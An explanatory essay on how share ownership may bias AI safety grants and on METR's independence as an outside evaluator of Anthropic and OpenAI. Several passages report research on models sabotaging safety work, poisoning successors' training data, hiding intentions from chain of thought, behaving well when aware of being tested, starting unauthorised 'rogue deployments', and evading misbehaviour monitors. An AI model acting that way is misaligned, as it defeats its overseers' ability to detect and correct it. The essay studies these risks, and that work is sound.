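The OpenAI Foundation is almost completely exposed, since nearly everything it owns is a claim on OpenAI. Anthropic's fund is also almost completely exposed. The exposure of Moskovitz and Tuna's giving depends on which Forbes estimate of their stake is right. A $12 billion stake would be 54% of the total when added to Good Ventures' $10.1 billion, and a $2 billion stake would be about 17%. This assumes that the $10.1 billion doesn't already include the shares.

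Control over grants varies more. People from OpenAI make important decisions at the OpenAI Foundation. Bret Taylor chairs both the foundation and the company, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026), and Zaremba, who runs the AI resilience programme, co-founded OpenAI. Anthropic owns its fund but has not yet explained who will choose the grants. Coefficient's own staff investigate and recommend grants, and they can know where their main donors' money is invested even if they own no Anthropic shares themselves.

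Anthropic's employees choose their own charities. Many will probably give through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity. Donors can claim a tax deduction when they contribute and recommend grants later, with no fixed deadline. They can also give away shares and keep the voting rights. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has irrevocable rights to vote 4.6 million shares that already belong to donor-advised funds. The founders will together direct 50.1% of the company's votes through a separate entity, however many shares they keep, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

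Most grantees could not affect the share price. A team that studies how a model stores facts is unlikely to drive away any of Anthropic's customers, and a food bank that receives OpenAI money has no effect on OpenAI's value. The exceptions are grantees that could bring about costly laws, delay a profitable model or expose serious wrongdoing, such as campaign groups, some policy institutes, investigative journalists and organisations that test models before release.

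### What a grant could cost a shareholder

If a grant makes an event that would hurt an AI company more likely, a shareholder's expected loss is the value of her stake, multiplied by the increase in the event's probability and by the fraction of the company's value that the event would destroy. Suppose a campaign group wants a law that would cut Anthropic's value by a fifth, and a grant to the group would raise the chance of that law by 0.1 percentage points. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a 0.8% stake is worth $12 billion. The law would cost the holder $2.4 billion, so the grant would cost her an expected $2.4 million on top of the money paid to the group.

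The same grant would cost other holders very different amounts:

| Holder | Value of Anthropic shares | Expected cost of the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | $5 million | $1,000 |
| Moskovitz and Tuna's non-profit, at 0.13% | $2 billion | $400,000 |
| Moskovitz and Tuna's non-profit, at 0.8% | $12 billion | $2.4 million |
| One founder before giving any shares away | $20 billion | $4 million |
| The same founder after giving away 80% | $4 billion | $800,000 |
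| Public Benefit Fund | $71 billion | $14 million |

If the grant itself were $1 million, a non-profit with a 0.8% stake would pay $3.4 million in all for the same result. It might still be a very good grant, because a funder who believes that AI could kill everyone should gladly give up $2.4 million of future grants for a 0.1-point better chance of a law that would greatly reduce the danger. A funder with such a stake may still make the grant, but she has a $2.4 million incentive to doubt that the law would work.

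The assumed effect of 0.1 percentage points per $1 million grant is also generous. At that rate, 100 grants would raise the chance of the law by ten points, and few campaigns are that effective. If a grant raised the chance by only 0.01 points, the expected cost to the 0.8% holder would fall to $240,000.

Owning shares can also make a grant more attractive. If a disaster would destroy a fifth of Anthropic's value, research that lowered its probability by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $2.4 million to the same shareholder. If she thought this research and the campaign were equally good for the world, she would have a $4.8 million financial incentive to choose the research. A funder could therefore neglect campaigns for limits while sincerely supporting work that makes AI safer.

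### What these donors have funded so far

Many people in the field expect money from AI shares to go more to technical research than to advocacy for limits on developers. Transformer predicts that little Anthropic money will reach PauseAI, Evitable or MIRI, which want much tighter limits on AI development or a halt to it. It notes that Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, has argued for measures that reduce risk without slowing companies down. It also quotes Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, alleging that Coefficient does not fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". The article discloses that Coefficient is Transformer's main funder.

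The OpenAI Foundation's grants only partly match the prediction. In 2024 it gave away $7.6 million, about a quarter of which went to a safety fund ($1 million) and to the University of California, Berkeley, for research on controlling very advanced AI ($950,000). In 2025 it gave about $41 million, nearly all of it to community groups. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces another $50 million for 163 non-profits that provide local services, arts or journalism. The recipients don't have to use OpenAI products. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), the foundation has approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars.

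None of these announced programmes is aimed at groups that campaign for limits on developers, but most of the money has not gone to technical safety research either. The foundation's board may think disease research and community projects are more useful. These causes are also popular and pose no threat to OpenAI, so the board could have chosen them for charitable or commercial reasons.

Coefficient's record matches the prediction more closely. Its largest recent safety grants, such as those to Resolution and Redwood Research, pay for technical work. In early 2025 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, wrote that Good Ventures had stopped funding several organizations and kinds of work, including MIRI, many Republican-leaning think tanks, many foreign think tanks, and research on whether digital minds could have experiences. A wish to avoid controversy explains this list better than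 Anthropic's share price, which gives a donor no reason to drop research on digital minds. The same wish would also discourage grants to PauseAI.

US law is another reason to favour research. Private foundations such as Good Ventures can't fund political campaigns and face heavy taxes if they pay directly for lobbying. This rules out funding some advocacy groups, but not MIRI, which is an ordinary charity. Open Philanthropy funded technical research before Anthropic existed, so at least some of its preference for research came before the shares.

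Some of Coefficient's grants could hurt Anthropic. Coefficient has given at least $3.7 million to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, where the article questioning where Anthropic's money will go appeared. Kevin Bass, who writes on Substack, argues that the same grants help Anthropic. He claims that Tarbell promotes fear of AI, which raises the value of Anthropic's shares, and that those shares help fund Coefficient and METR, which tests Anthropic's models. Protos did not check his claims. METR refuses money from AI companies, and no published evidence shows that anyone has sold the Moskovitz and Tuna shares to pay for a grant.

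Elmore says that Coefficient helps Anthropic by withholding money from people who call AI dangerous, while Bass says that it helps Anthropic by funding them. They can't both be right about what serves the company. If critics can read either choice as proof of the same motive, the choice is weak evidence of that motive.

Tallinn is the clearest exception to the prediction. He invested in Anthropic, but he also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, signed its 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and has supported MIRI. He evidently thought he could own part of an AI company and still ask it to pause. However, the institute's largest known donation was $665 million from Vitalik Buterin, who made his fortune in cryptocurrency. The best-funded organisation campaigning for a pause therefore got most of its money from someone without a comparable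 stake in AI companies. This fits the prediction, though one donor is too few to establish a pattern.

Anthropic itself has given money to Public First Action, a group that campaigns on AI policy, though it gave company money rather than shares. Anthropic says it wants more attention to the policy debate, and it supports tighter controls on exports of advanced chips. Such controls would hold back Chinese competitors, so the donation is weak evidence that the company or its staff will fund efforts to limit Anthropic.

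The employees' gifts will be a better test once they are made. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the money will go to effective altruist groups and AI safety research, but other causes will get some of it. The US Treasury Secretary has said that at least one co-founder will give to a savings programme for children, and animal welfare groups expect more support. Anthropic's own fund may do little for safety research. The company says that it keeps safety and interpretability work in-house because this work has commercial as well as public value, and that it wants the fund to try things that don't fit inside a business, such as payments to particular groups of people.

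Coefficient can be tested without waiting for the employees. Its main donors' stake in Anthropic was worth far more at the end of 2026 than a year earlier. If this financial exposure influences grants, support for work that could hurt Anthropic should have fallen relative to support for similar work that could hurt only its competitors. Someone with access to Coefficient's grant applications could check this, adjusting for changes in the quality of proposals.

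### Donors who don't profit

Moskovitz has replied to his critics that the donated shares bring him no personal benefit. This is a good answer to the charge that he makes grants to enrich himself, since he can't spend a non-profit's money on himself. But funders also care about how much they can give away. If a charity holds $12 billion in one stock, its chief executive has a reason to want that stock to rise even if her salary stays the same, because the charity could then pay for more malaria nets or more AI research. That generous motive also gives her a reason to hope that a law that would be costly to the company will fail.

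The reply is weaker for people who have pledged shares but not yet given them. The founders will keep a fifth of their equity, about $4 billion each at the listing price, so each would still lose some $800 million if Anthropic's value fell by a fifth. Donors also get tax benefits. UCLA Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Tax-Exempt IPO Move to Stoke Congress’ Ire* explains that they can deduct the full market value of the shares from their income and avoid tax on the gain. An employee who received her shares for almost nothing therefore gets a larger deduction if the price is high on the day she gives, though she would still be richer if she sold the shares and kept the money.

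Matching makes what a donor can achieve depend more on the share price. If an employee with a three-to-one match gives 10,000 shares at $83, charities receive 40,000 shares worth $3.3 million. If the price falls by a fifth before she gives, they receive about $660,000 less, of which only $166,000 comes from her own shares. An employee who cares about a particular charity could easily see a fall in Anthropic's share price as a setback for that charity.

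### Selling the shares

A funder can end its exposure to an AI company by selling its shares. Selling became much easier once Anthropic's shares began trading, and a charity pays little or no tax on the gain. If the non-profit that holds the Moskovitz and Tuna stake sold it and bought a broad mix of investments, a law that hurt Anthropic would hardly affect the non-profit's budget. The money would still have come from Anthropic, but past profits don't give a funder a reason to protect the company.

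Contracts prevent many holders from selling their shares immediately. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* describes a schedule that releases shares in stages over many months, with up to 3 billion becoming available on one date no later than 180 days after the prospectus. Each founder sold about 3.4 million shares in the listing, worth $280 million but only 1.4% of their holding. A funder's grants are most likely to reflect its financial exposure to the company if it makes them before it can sell.

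Some funders may not want to sell their shares. The growth of Anthropic's fund depends on the company's value, so its designers evidently expect to hold shares for a long time. The OpenAI Foundation's purpose includes overseeing OpenAI, and it might think a large stake helps it do so. Donors who believe AI will transform the economy may also expect the shares to keep rising, and therefore expect that selling early would leave less for charity. Even if they are right, they could be exposed to a fall in the share price for years. A foundation that keeps its shares for this reason should at least tell grantees how much of its wealth is in one company.

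### Thousands of donors

Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, and its staff and founders are interested in causes ranging from AI safety to farm animals and children's savings. Moskovitz also gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so Coefficient doesn't control all of his giving. A campaign group that one donor refuses can apply to another, and donations from even a small minority of Anthropic's staff could transform a group as small as PauseAI. If 1% of the $23 billion that TechCrunch estimates employees have pledged went to such groups, they would receive $230 million before any matching donations.

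Relying on the same advisers could narrow this variety. Few employees have time to study dozens of charities, and Coefficient, Longview Philanthropy and others offer to do it for them. The head of an animal charity told the Associated Press that getting to know these advisers may matter more than meeting Anthropic's staff. Advisers have reasons to recommend uncontroversial groups, since a client who works at Anthropic may object to a suggestion to fund a group that wants to close the company. This would add to the selection effect even if no employee asked advisers to leave such groups out.

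Having many donors also doesn't remove a grantee's conflict of interest if the grantee depends on them as a group. Anthropic's safety policy requires its outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company, but Karnofsky has pointed out that the company's employees could become a major source of donations for the non-profits best able to do the reviewing. Even if a reviewer received small gifts from 500 employees and didn't depend on any one of them, its funding would still depend on the value of Anthropic's shares.

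### Ford and the 1969 law

The Ford Foundation had a similar problem with its shares in Ford Motor. Henry Ford and his son Edsel created the foundation in 1936 and left it most of their shares, largely to avoid inheritance taxes that might have forced the family to sell. By the early 1950s the foundation owned nearly 90% of the company, but its shares carried no votes, so the family stayed in control. Similarly, Anthropic's founders plan to give away most of their shares while keeping a majority of the votes.

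The Ford Foundation's trustees decided to diversify its investments. In January 1956 it sold 10.2 million Ford shares to the public for more than $600 million, then the largest share sale in American history. It sold its last Ford shares in 1974. Selling the shares made its income less dependent on car sales and left it freer to offend the car industry. In 1970 it helped start the Natural Resources Defense Council, whose lawyers later forced the government to limit lead in the air, most of which came from car exhausts. Henry Ford II, Henry Ford's grandson, left the foundation's board a few years later, complaining that it had lost sight of the capitalism that paid for it.

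This example is encouraging, but the foundation had almost two decades to sell its shares, trustees who were increasingly independent of the Ford family, and no reason to fear that Ford's products would cause a global catastrophe in the meantime. AI safety grantmakers who expect extremely powerful systems within a few years can't count on having that much time. Selling shares also doesn't ensure bold grants, since a foundation may avoid controversy for other reasons.

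Congress limited foundations' business holdings in 1969 because it worried that rich families were using foundations to keep control of companies while charities received little. A private foundation and its insiders, such as donors, their relatives and the foundation's managers, may generally together own no more than 20% of a company's voting shares, or 35% if an outsider controls the company. A foundation that receives too many shares as a gift usually has five years to dispose of the excess. A foundation may hold up to 2% however much its insiders own. In 2006, Congress extended the limits to donor-advised funds.

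These rules would do little about the conflicts in AI philanthropy. The OpenAI Foundation owns more than 20% of OpenAI, but it isn't legally a private foundation. It is therefore also exempt from the requirement to spend about 5% of its investment assets each year, which would be some $8 billion on holdings of $167 billion. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund is a subsidiary of the company, so foundation rules don't cover it. Moskovitz and Tuna's stake is below 2% even on the highest estimate.

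The law limits how much of a company a private foundation can own, because Congress was concerned about control, but it doesn't limit how much of the foundation's wealth can depend on that company. The founders' pledges are the clearest example. If each founder put the promised 80% into a new private foundation, each foundation would receive about $16 billion of Anthropic shares, or just over 1% of the company. That is below the 2% exemption, so the foundation could keep every share indefinitely, even though all of its wealth would depend on Anthropic.

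## Evaluators that depend on companies for access

An evaluator is an outside body that tests a developer's models or reviews its safety claims. Even if it refuses all money from AI companies and their shareholders, it still depends on those companies for access to models and internal documents, permission to publish, and invitations to do further evaluations.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that studies whether the makers of advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. It is the most useful example because it takes no fees from developers, works with most of the leading ones and publishes a good deal about the terms of that work. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

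### METR's money

METR is funded mainly by donations, plus a small contract to advise the European AI Office. Its named supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the UK's AI Security Institute and people at the trading firm Jane Street. METR's list of posts, *Updates*, records commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Protos doubled this to an "annualized" $142 million, which is misleading because commitments can cover several years and may be far lower in the next six months.

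METR has tightened its rule on gifts from developers' staff. In an undated appeal on the effective altruism movement's forum, METR was open to such gifts if they made up less than half of its funding and did not come from senior decision-makers. Under that rule, Anthropic's employees could have supplied nearly half the budget of an organisation that reviews Anthropic. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any donation made by a frontier AI company's employees or at their direction. The ban may be expensive, given how much Anthropic's staff have pledged to charity. It also addresses most of Karnofsky's worry that reviewers could come to rely on those employees.

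A restriction on gifts from employees may not cover former employees who still own shares. METR also takes money from pooled funds, such as Longview Philanthropy's, where many donors contribute and the managers choose the grants. An Anthropic employee's gift to such a fund could reach METR without her directing it there. There is no evidence that this has happened, and METR could prevent it by asking the funds to exclude such money from its grants.

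Developers give METR free use of their models. METR's *Featured Research* names Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have provided access and tokens, the units of text that developers charge for. METR calls the amount significant and uses it for engineering and general research as well as evaluations. In its forum appeal, METR listed free access as one of its conflicting incentives. If a company cut METR off, donors could pay for tokens but not for access to an unreleased model.

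Other evaluators don't think they should refuse payment. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be fairly compensated, as in larger, well-established industries. A fee gives an evaluator an obvious reason to please its client. METR avoids this by refusing payment, but it still needs the same access as a paid evaluator.

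METR also has personal ties to the industry, and has disclosed social ties. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, founded by Paul Christiano, who once shared a house with Dario Amodei and Karnofsky. Its staff include Ajeya Cotra, formerly a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, and Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI's economic research team after warning of pressure to act as the company's advocate. Such ties don't necessarily favor the companies, since Cunningham might well be harder on OpenAI than a stranger would be. METR promises to disclose in its assessments any conflict of interest it has not managed to remove.

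### Why an unpaid evaluator might hold back

A developer can stop inviting an evaluator to test its models. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* reports that in the first half of 2023 METR tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release, then seemed to have no special access to new models for some time. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR describing its early work with developers as informal and expressing hope for formal commitments on access.

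The lapse may have had ordinary causes. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the AI Lab Watch post, who seemed to have inside knowledge of the arrangements, wrote that Anthropic had been rebuilding the systems that run its models and that both organisations kept changing their points of contact. But an evaluator may find it hard to tell whether a company that stops replying is busy or annoyed, so it has reason to be careful even if no company has ever punished it.

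Even an evaluator that cares only about informing the public may withhold a finding to protect its access. Suppose the company would prefer that the evaluator omit one finding, and publishing it would raise the chance of losing next year's access by five percentage points. If that access would produce 40 equally important findings, publishing would lose two findings on average, so the evaluator would inform the public more by withholding the one. It should publish only if the added risk is below 2.5 percentage points.

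The added risk may often be that small, because companies need credible evaluators too. A favourable review does little for a developer if nobody believes it, and few organisations have METR's experience. A company that dropped METR after a harsh report would also attract attention. But METR's account of its work suggests that fear of losing access does affect its decisions.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The four companies gave METR their most capable internal models and a wide range of private information. They had no right to approve the final report, and METR considered this a meaningful improvement on some earlier arrangements. But until a company approved the use of its private information, it could withdraw without METR telling anyone.

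METR admits that its need for good relationships with companies affected both this exit option and its smaller decisions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capability or safety. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Leaving out weak claims is good practice, but an evaluator with no relationship to protect might have looked for enough evidence to defend them. The comparisons are a bigger loss, because customers and regulators would want to know which company was more careful.

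The report's main conclusion was still unwelcome to all four companies. METR judged that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents that run without anyone's knowledge or permission), though not ones that would be very hard to stop. The companies seem to have influenced the details and comparisons more than the overall verdict.

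METR faced similar pressure when it and Redwood Research investigated OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face. They had planned two days at the company but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, OpenAI redacted private information from their report, and they changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. But they admitted weighing the risk that a harsh report would deter developers from calling in outsiders after the next serious incident.

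### Kevin Bass's accusation

In September 2026 Kevin Bass, the Substack writer who also accused the Tarbell Center of promoting fear of AI, called on Congress to investigate METR's ties to Anthropic. His post on X drew nearly five million views. He argues that METR can't be trusted to criticise Anthropic because Dustin Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help fund Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, which support METR.

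The claim about the shares is unproven because Moskovitz and Tuna have not clearly identified the non-profit that received their stake. Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook, so he could support METR generously even if Anthropic's shares were worthless.

METR's public list of supporters doesn't include Coefficient or Good Ventures, but it ends with "many others", so this doesn't rule out a grant. The list does include Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose giving Jaan Tallinn set up. Tallinn and Eric Schmidt were both early investors in Anthropic. METR therefore has donors with past or present stakes in Anthropic, though the documents support a different funding route from the one Bass describes.

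The list gives no amounts, which matter more than the names. If Schmidt Sciences supplied 2% of METR's budget, METR could easily do without the money, but losing a donor that supplied 40% could force it to cut staff. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sorts information, including information about funding, into six levels of confidentiality, from public to highly restricted. Some donors may have good reasons for privacy, but METR could still publish the share of its budget that comes from donors with large holdings in AI companies without naming any of them.

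Coefficient and METR answer only part of the accusation. Berger says the shares did not literally go to Coefficient, but they may still give its main donors more to spend. METR says in its conflict-of-interest policy, which Protos quotes, that it has never been paid for an assessment that identifies a company and that it "strives to be supported by broad and independent funders". This answers a charge that Anthropic pays METR, but Bass alleges an indirect benefit.

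Even if Anthropic shares did pay for METR's work, this would stop METR from criticising the company only if a donor threatened to withdraw or METR feared that one would. METR's reviews of Anthropic are a better guide to whether it can criticise the company than its list of donors.

### What METR has disputed and accepted

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report on whether its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models might sabotage people's work in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. It examined nine ways this could happen, such as a model tampering with safety research or poisoning the training data of its successors, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, and on each of the nine ways.

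METR objected to parts of the reasoning. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its intentions on complex tasks, but METR replied that a model might pursue a bad goal almost by instinct, without writing it down in its chain of thought, the reasoning it produces before it answers. METR also thought Anthropic was too confident that the model's good behaviour in safety tests did not come from recognising that it was being tested. Its third objection was that Anthropic had not explained how hard some kinds of sabotage would be. METR classed these three issues as significant but not serious enough to overturn the conclusion, and listed nine minor ones. An earlier draft of the review had listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. Anthropic fixed many of them before publication, although METR added some new ones.

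METR asked Anthropic whether training had put pressure on the chain of thought. Such pressure could teach a model to keep bad intentions out of its written reasoning. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. A reviewer who wanted only to please the company could have accepted that answer, but METR asked for details. Anthropic then looked again, found that its answer might be wrong and revised its report.

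METR had limited means of checking other answers. It planned private interviews with employees who had not seen the company's answers, but had completed only one by the time it published. That employee's account matched the company's. METR could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing had gone into the models. Under a confidentiality agreement, Anthropic could also review METR's text before publication, though it made no changes. METR's review is good evidence that Anthropic's argument was sound if its private statements were true, but weaker evidence that those statements were true.

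METR was harsher in May 2026, when it found that Anthropic had given inadequate evidence for a claim in its February risk report (METR, 2026). Anthropic had argued there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. It had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, which METR criticised for its small sample, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR added that the argument overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could automate all of it.

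METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after Opus 4.6's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. This is a reasonable way to judge the model, but it means that Anthropic released it before anyone had made what METR considered an adequate case on this risk.

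METR published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and recommended reading the original. Readers can therefore see what the company got wrong the first time. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's report relied heavily on private evidence, and that METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. Two months earlier, METR (2026) had seen the full text of a report on sabotage by the same model and judged whether the redactions were fair.

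These reviews disprove the claim that METR can't criticise Anthropic. Bass has a better case when he calls the reviews positive, since METR accepted Anthropic's main conclusion both times. The pattern seems to have continued that autumn, when Zvi Mowshowitz titled an item on his blog thezvi "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". METR would have reached the same verdicts if the risk really was low, and no catastrophe has suggested otherwise. But criticising a survey causes Anthropic some embarrassment, whereas finding a model too dangerous to use could make it lose a product. METR has not yet had to publish such a finding about Anthropic, so we can't tell from its record whether it would.

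### Staffing and revocable authority

SE Gyges's essay *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* makes a separate argument about METR's staffing and Anthropic's ability to take back whatever authority it gives. These problems would remain even if METR's donors had never owned shares in an AI company.

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving six METR employees nearly the same access as its own staff. The company has about 5,300 people, or nearly 900 for each evaluator. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who welcomed the step but said six people can't audit such a company. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and to leave some things unreviewed. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the arrangement "the best news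 I've seen all week" and exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

Krell is right if the aim is to check everything Anthropic does. But six experts can examine a few important claims thoroughly, as METR did with far less access when it asked about training pressure. They are much less likely to find a problem nobody has thought to ask about.

A company can revoke an evaluator's authority, and more staff would not fix that. Anthropic has compared its arrangement to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in the largest banks, but a bank can't remove its inspectors, and METR has no such legal standing. An agreement with METR that Anthropic announced in September covered only eight weeks. Public promises make it harder for Anthropic to withdraw, since people would ask why. But a company could let an agreement expire quietly, or delay the documents that evaluators ask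 for, without breaking any promise.

### The terms that Anthropic and OpenAI offered

Amodei proposed in September that developers accept embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside a company with access close to an employee's. He wrote that they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon promised "editorial independence". But two people told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, because they feared losing trade secrets. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

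Anthropic disputed part of this account. It told Reuters that evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. Reuters relied on unnamed sources to describe the negotiations but had also seen an existing contract, which could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

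The companies also discussed having their own staff watch embedded evaluators at work. An employee may be less candid with an evaluator if a colleague is watching. Another rule they discussed would bar anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets, but it would also make it harder for evaluators to compare companies and leave each team more dependent on a single company.

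Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the METR arrangement on 15 October. Reuters describes the three tiers of access that the company is developing:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can publicly challenge the redactions |
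| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

METR is in the third tier. Six of its researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can demand redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can dispute these publicly without revealing the redacted material. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks. That matters because evaluators often learn what to ask for by talking to staff.

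SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after this review. A company may sensibly want to get to know an evaluator before trusting it with secrets, but this means SecureBio is judging Anthropic's work while hoping for access and freedom that only Anthropic can grant. Anthropic can also block the result. SecureBio's first-tier reviews therefore deserve less trust than METR's, even if its staff are just as honest.

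Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator should be independent, with no equity in the company it evaluates and no financial or operational dependence on it. METR clearly meets the financial criteria. Its operational independence from Anthropic is harder to argue for, since METR uses free tokens from developers and can't do this kind of work without their cooperation.

OpenAI has accepted similar principles. It wants developers and evaluators to agree on scope and access before testing begins. It also wants evaluators to disclose their methods and conflicts of interest, and to control their own findings. OpenAI routinely redacts confidential information but lets evaluators say whether it made major redactions. According to Reuters, METR can go further at Anthropic and publicly argue that a redaction was wrong. OpenAI has since signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators.

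OpenAI has also let outsiders look for flaws in its safeguards. In October a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to detect misbehaviour by its internal agents, and found several weaknesses that were new to the company or its field. METR had done a similar exercise at Anthropic in March. Companies have a commercial reason to allow this work because they benefit from learning about such weaknesses, but they gain less from an evaluator's overall judgement that their models are dangerous.

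More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a letter by evaluators that sets out minimum conditions for independent reviews. The signatories want evaluators to have control over their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that their privileged access "comes at a cost".

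The new publication rights soon mattered when, on 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and it added a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

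That reason is believable, since rivals would want to know how Anthropic uses AI to build better AI. But the same information is central to judging whether people could lose control of the process. The redactions in the 2025 sabotage review were small, and METR thought they were fair. Companies will probably redact more as their models do more of the research, because more of the most important evidence about risk will also be a trade secret. METR also found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might have read it differently, but outsiders can't check METR's reading.

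## Whether warnings about AI serve the companies that make it

Some critics think that research on catastrophic risk helps AI developers, even when outsiders pay for it and the results look damaging. They make three claims that people often treat as one: that warnings advertise how powerful AI is, that they lead to rules only large companies can meet, and that they draw attention away from the harm AI already does.

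Kevin Bass, who accused METR of depending on Anthropic's shares, makes the advertising claim when he argues that fear of AI raises their value. Timnit Gebru, the former Google researcher, combined this claim with the distraction claim in March 2023, in response to the Future of Life Institute's letter asking for a pause. She and three co-authors from the paper Google had objected to called the letter fearmongering and hype. They said it ignored present harms, such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few companies. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, argued that year that the real danger comes from the few corporations able to build large AI systems, and that talk of superhuman machines distracts from it.

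The claim about rules is more popular on the political right. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He blamed the company for state laws that he said were damaging start-ups. Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder whose post had provoked Sacks, called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

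### Why an industry might want regulation

Economists usually trace the idea of regulatory capture to George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article.

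Stigler explained why companies might prefer rules to cash. If the government subsidised oil refiners, new refiners would enter the business and share the money. A rule that keeps newcomers out protects the existing companies' profits for longer. He noted that the board regulating American airlines had not admitted a new main-route carrier since 1938.

He also tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks competed with railways mainly over short distances, so Stigler expected, and found, tighter limits in states where the average rail journey was short. States with many farm trucks or good roads had looser limits. Together, the three factors explained about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks. The railways' interests mattered, but so did those of farmers and perhaps the public's interest in protecting weaker roads.

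Under the theory, small companies can have more influence in politics than in the market, so the biggest don't always win. The smallest American refiners, for example, received import quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they used, compared with 3.8% for the largest. An admirer writing in ProMarket thought Stigler had overclaimed. The economist Sam Peltzman accepted Stigler's main insight but pointed out that a rule can both improve safety and favour large companies. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) summarises his examples, including American drug approval, whose costs an established company can bear much more easily than a small one.

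In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, explained how such rules win support. While reviewing proposed regulations in the 1970s, he had been surprised to find that companies did not always oppose costly rules and sometimes feared he would get rid of them. He compared this with laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers supported them because their legal competitors had to close for the day. The Baptists were sincere, and the laws might even have reduced drinking, but the bootleggers still made money from them.

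### Telling sincerity from strategy

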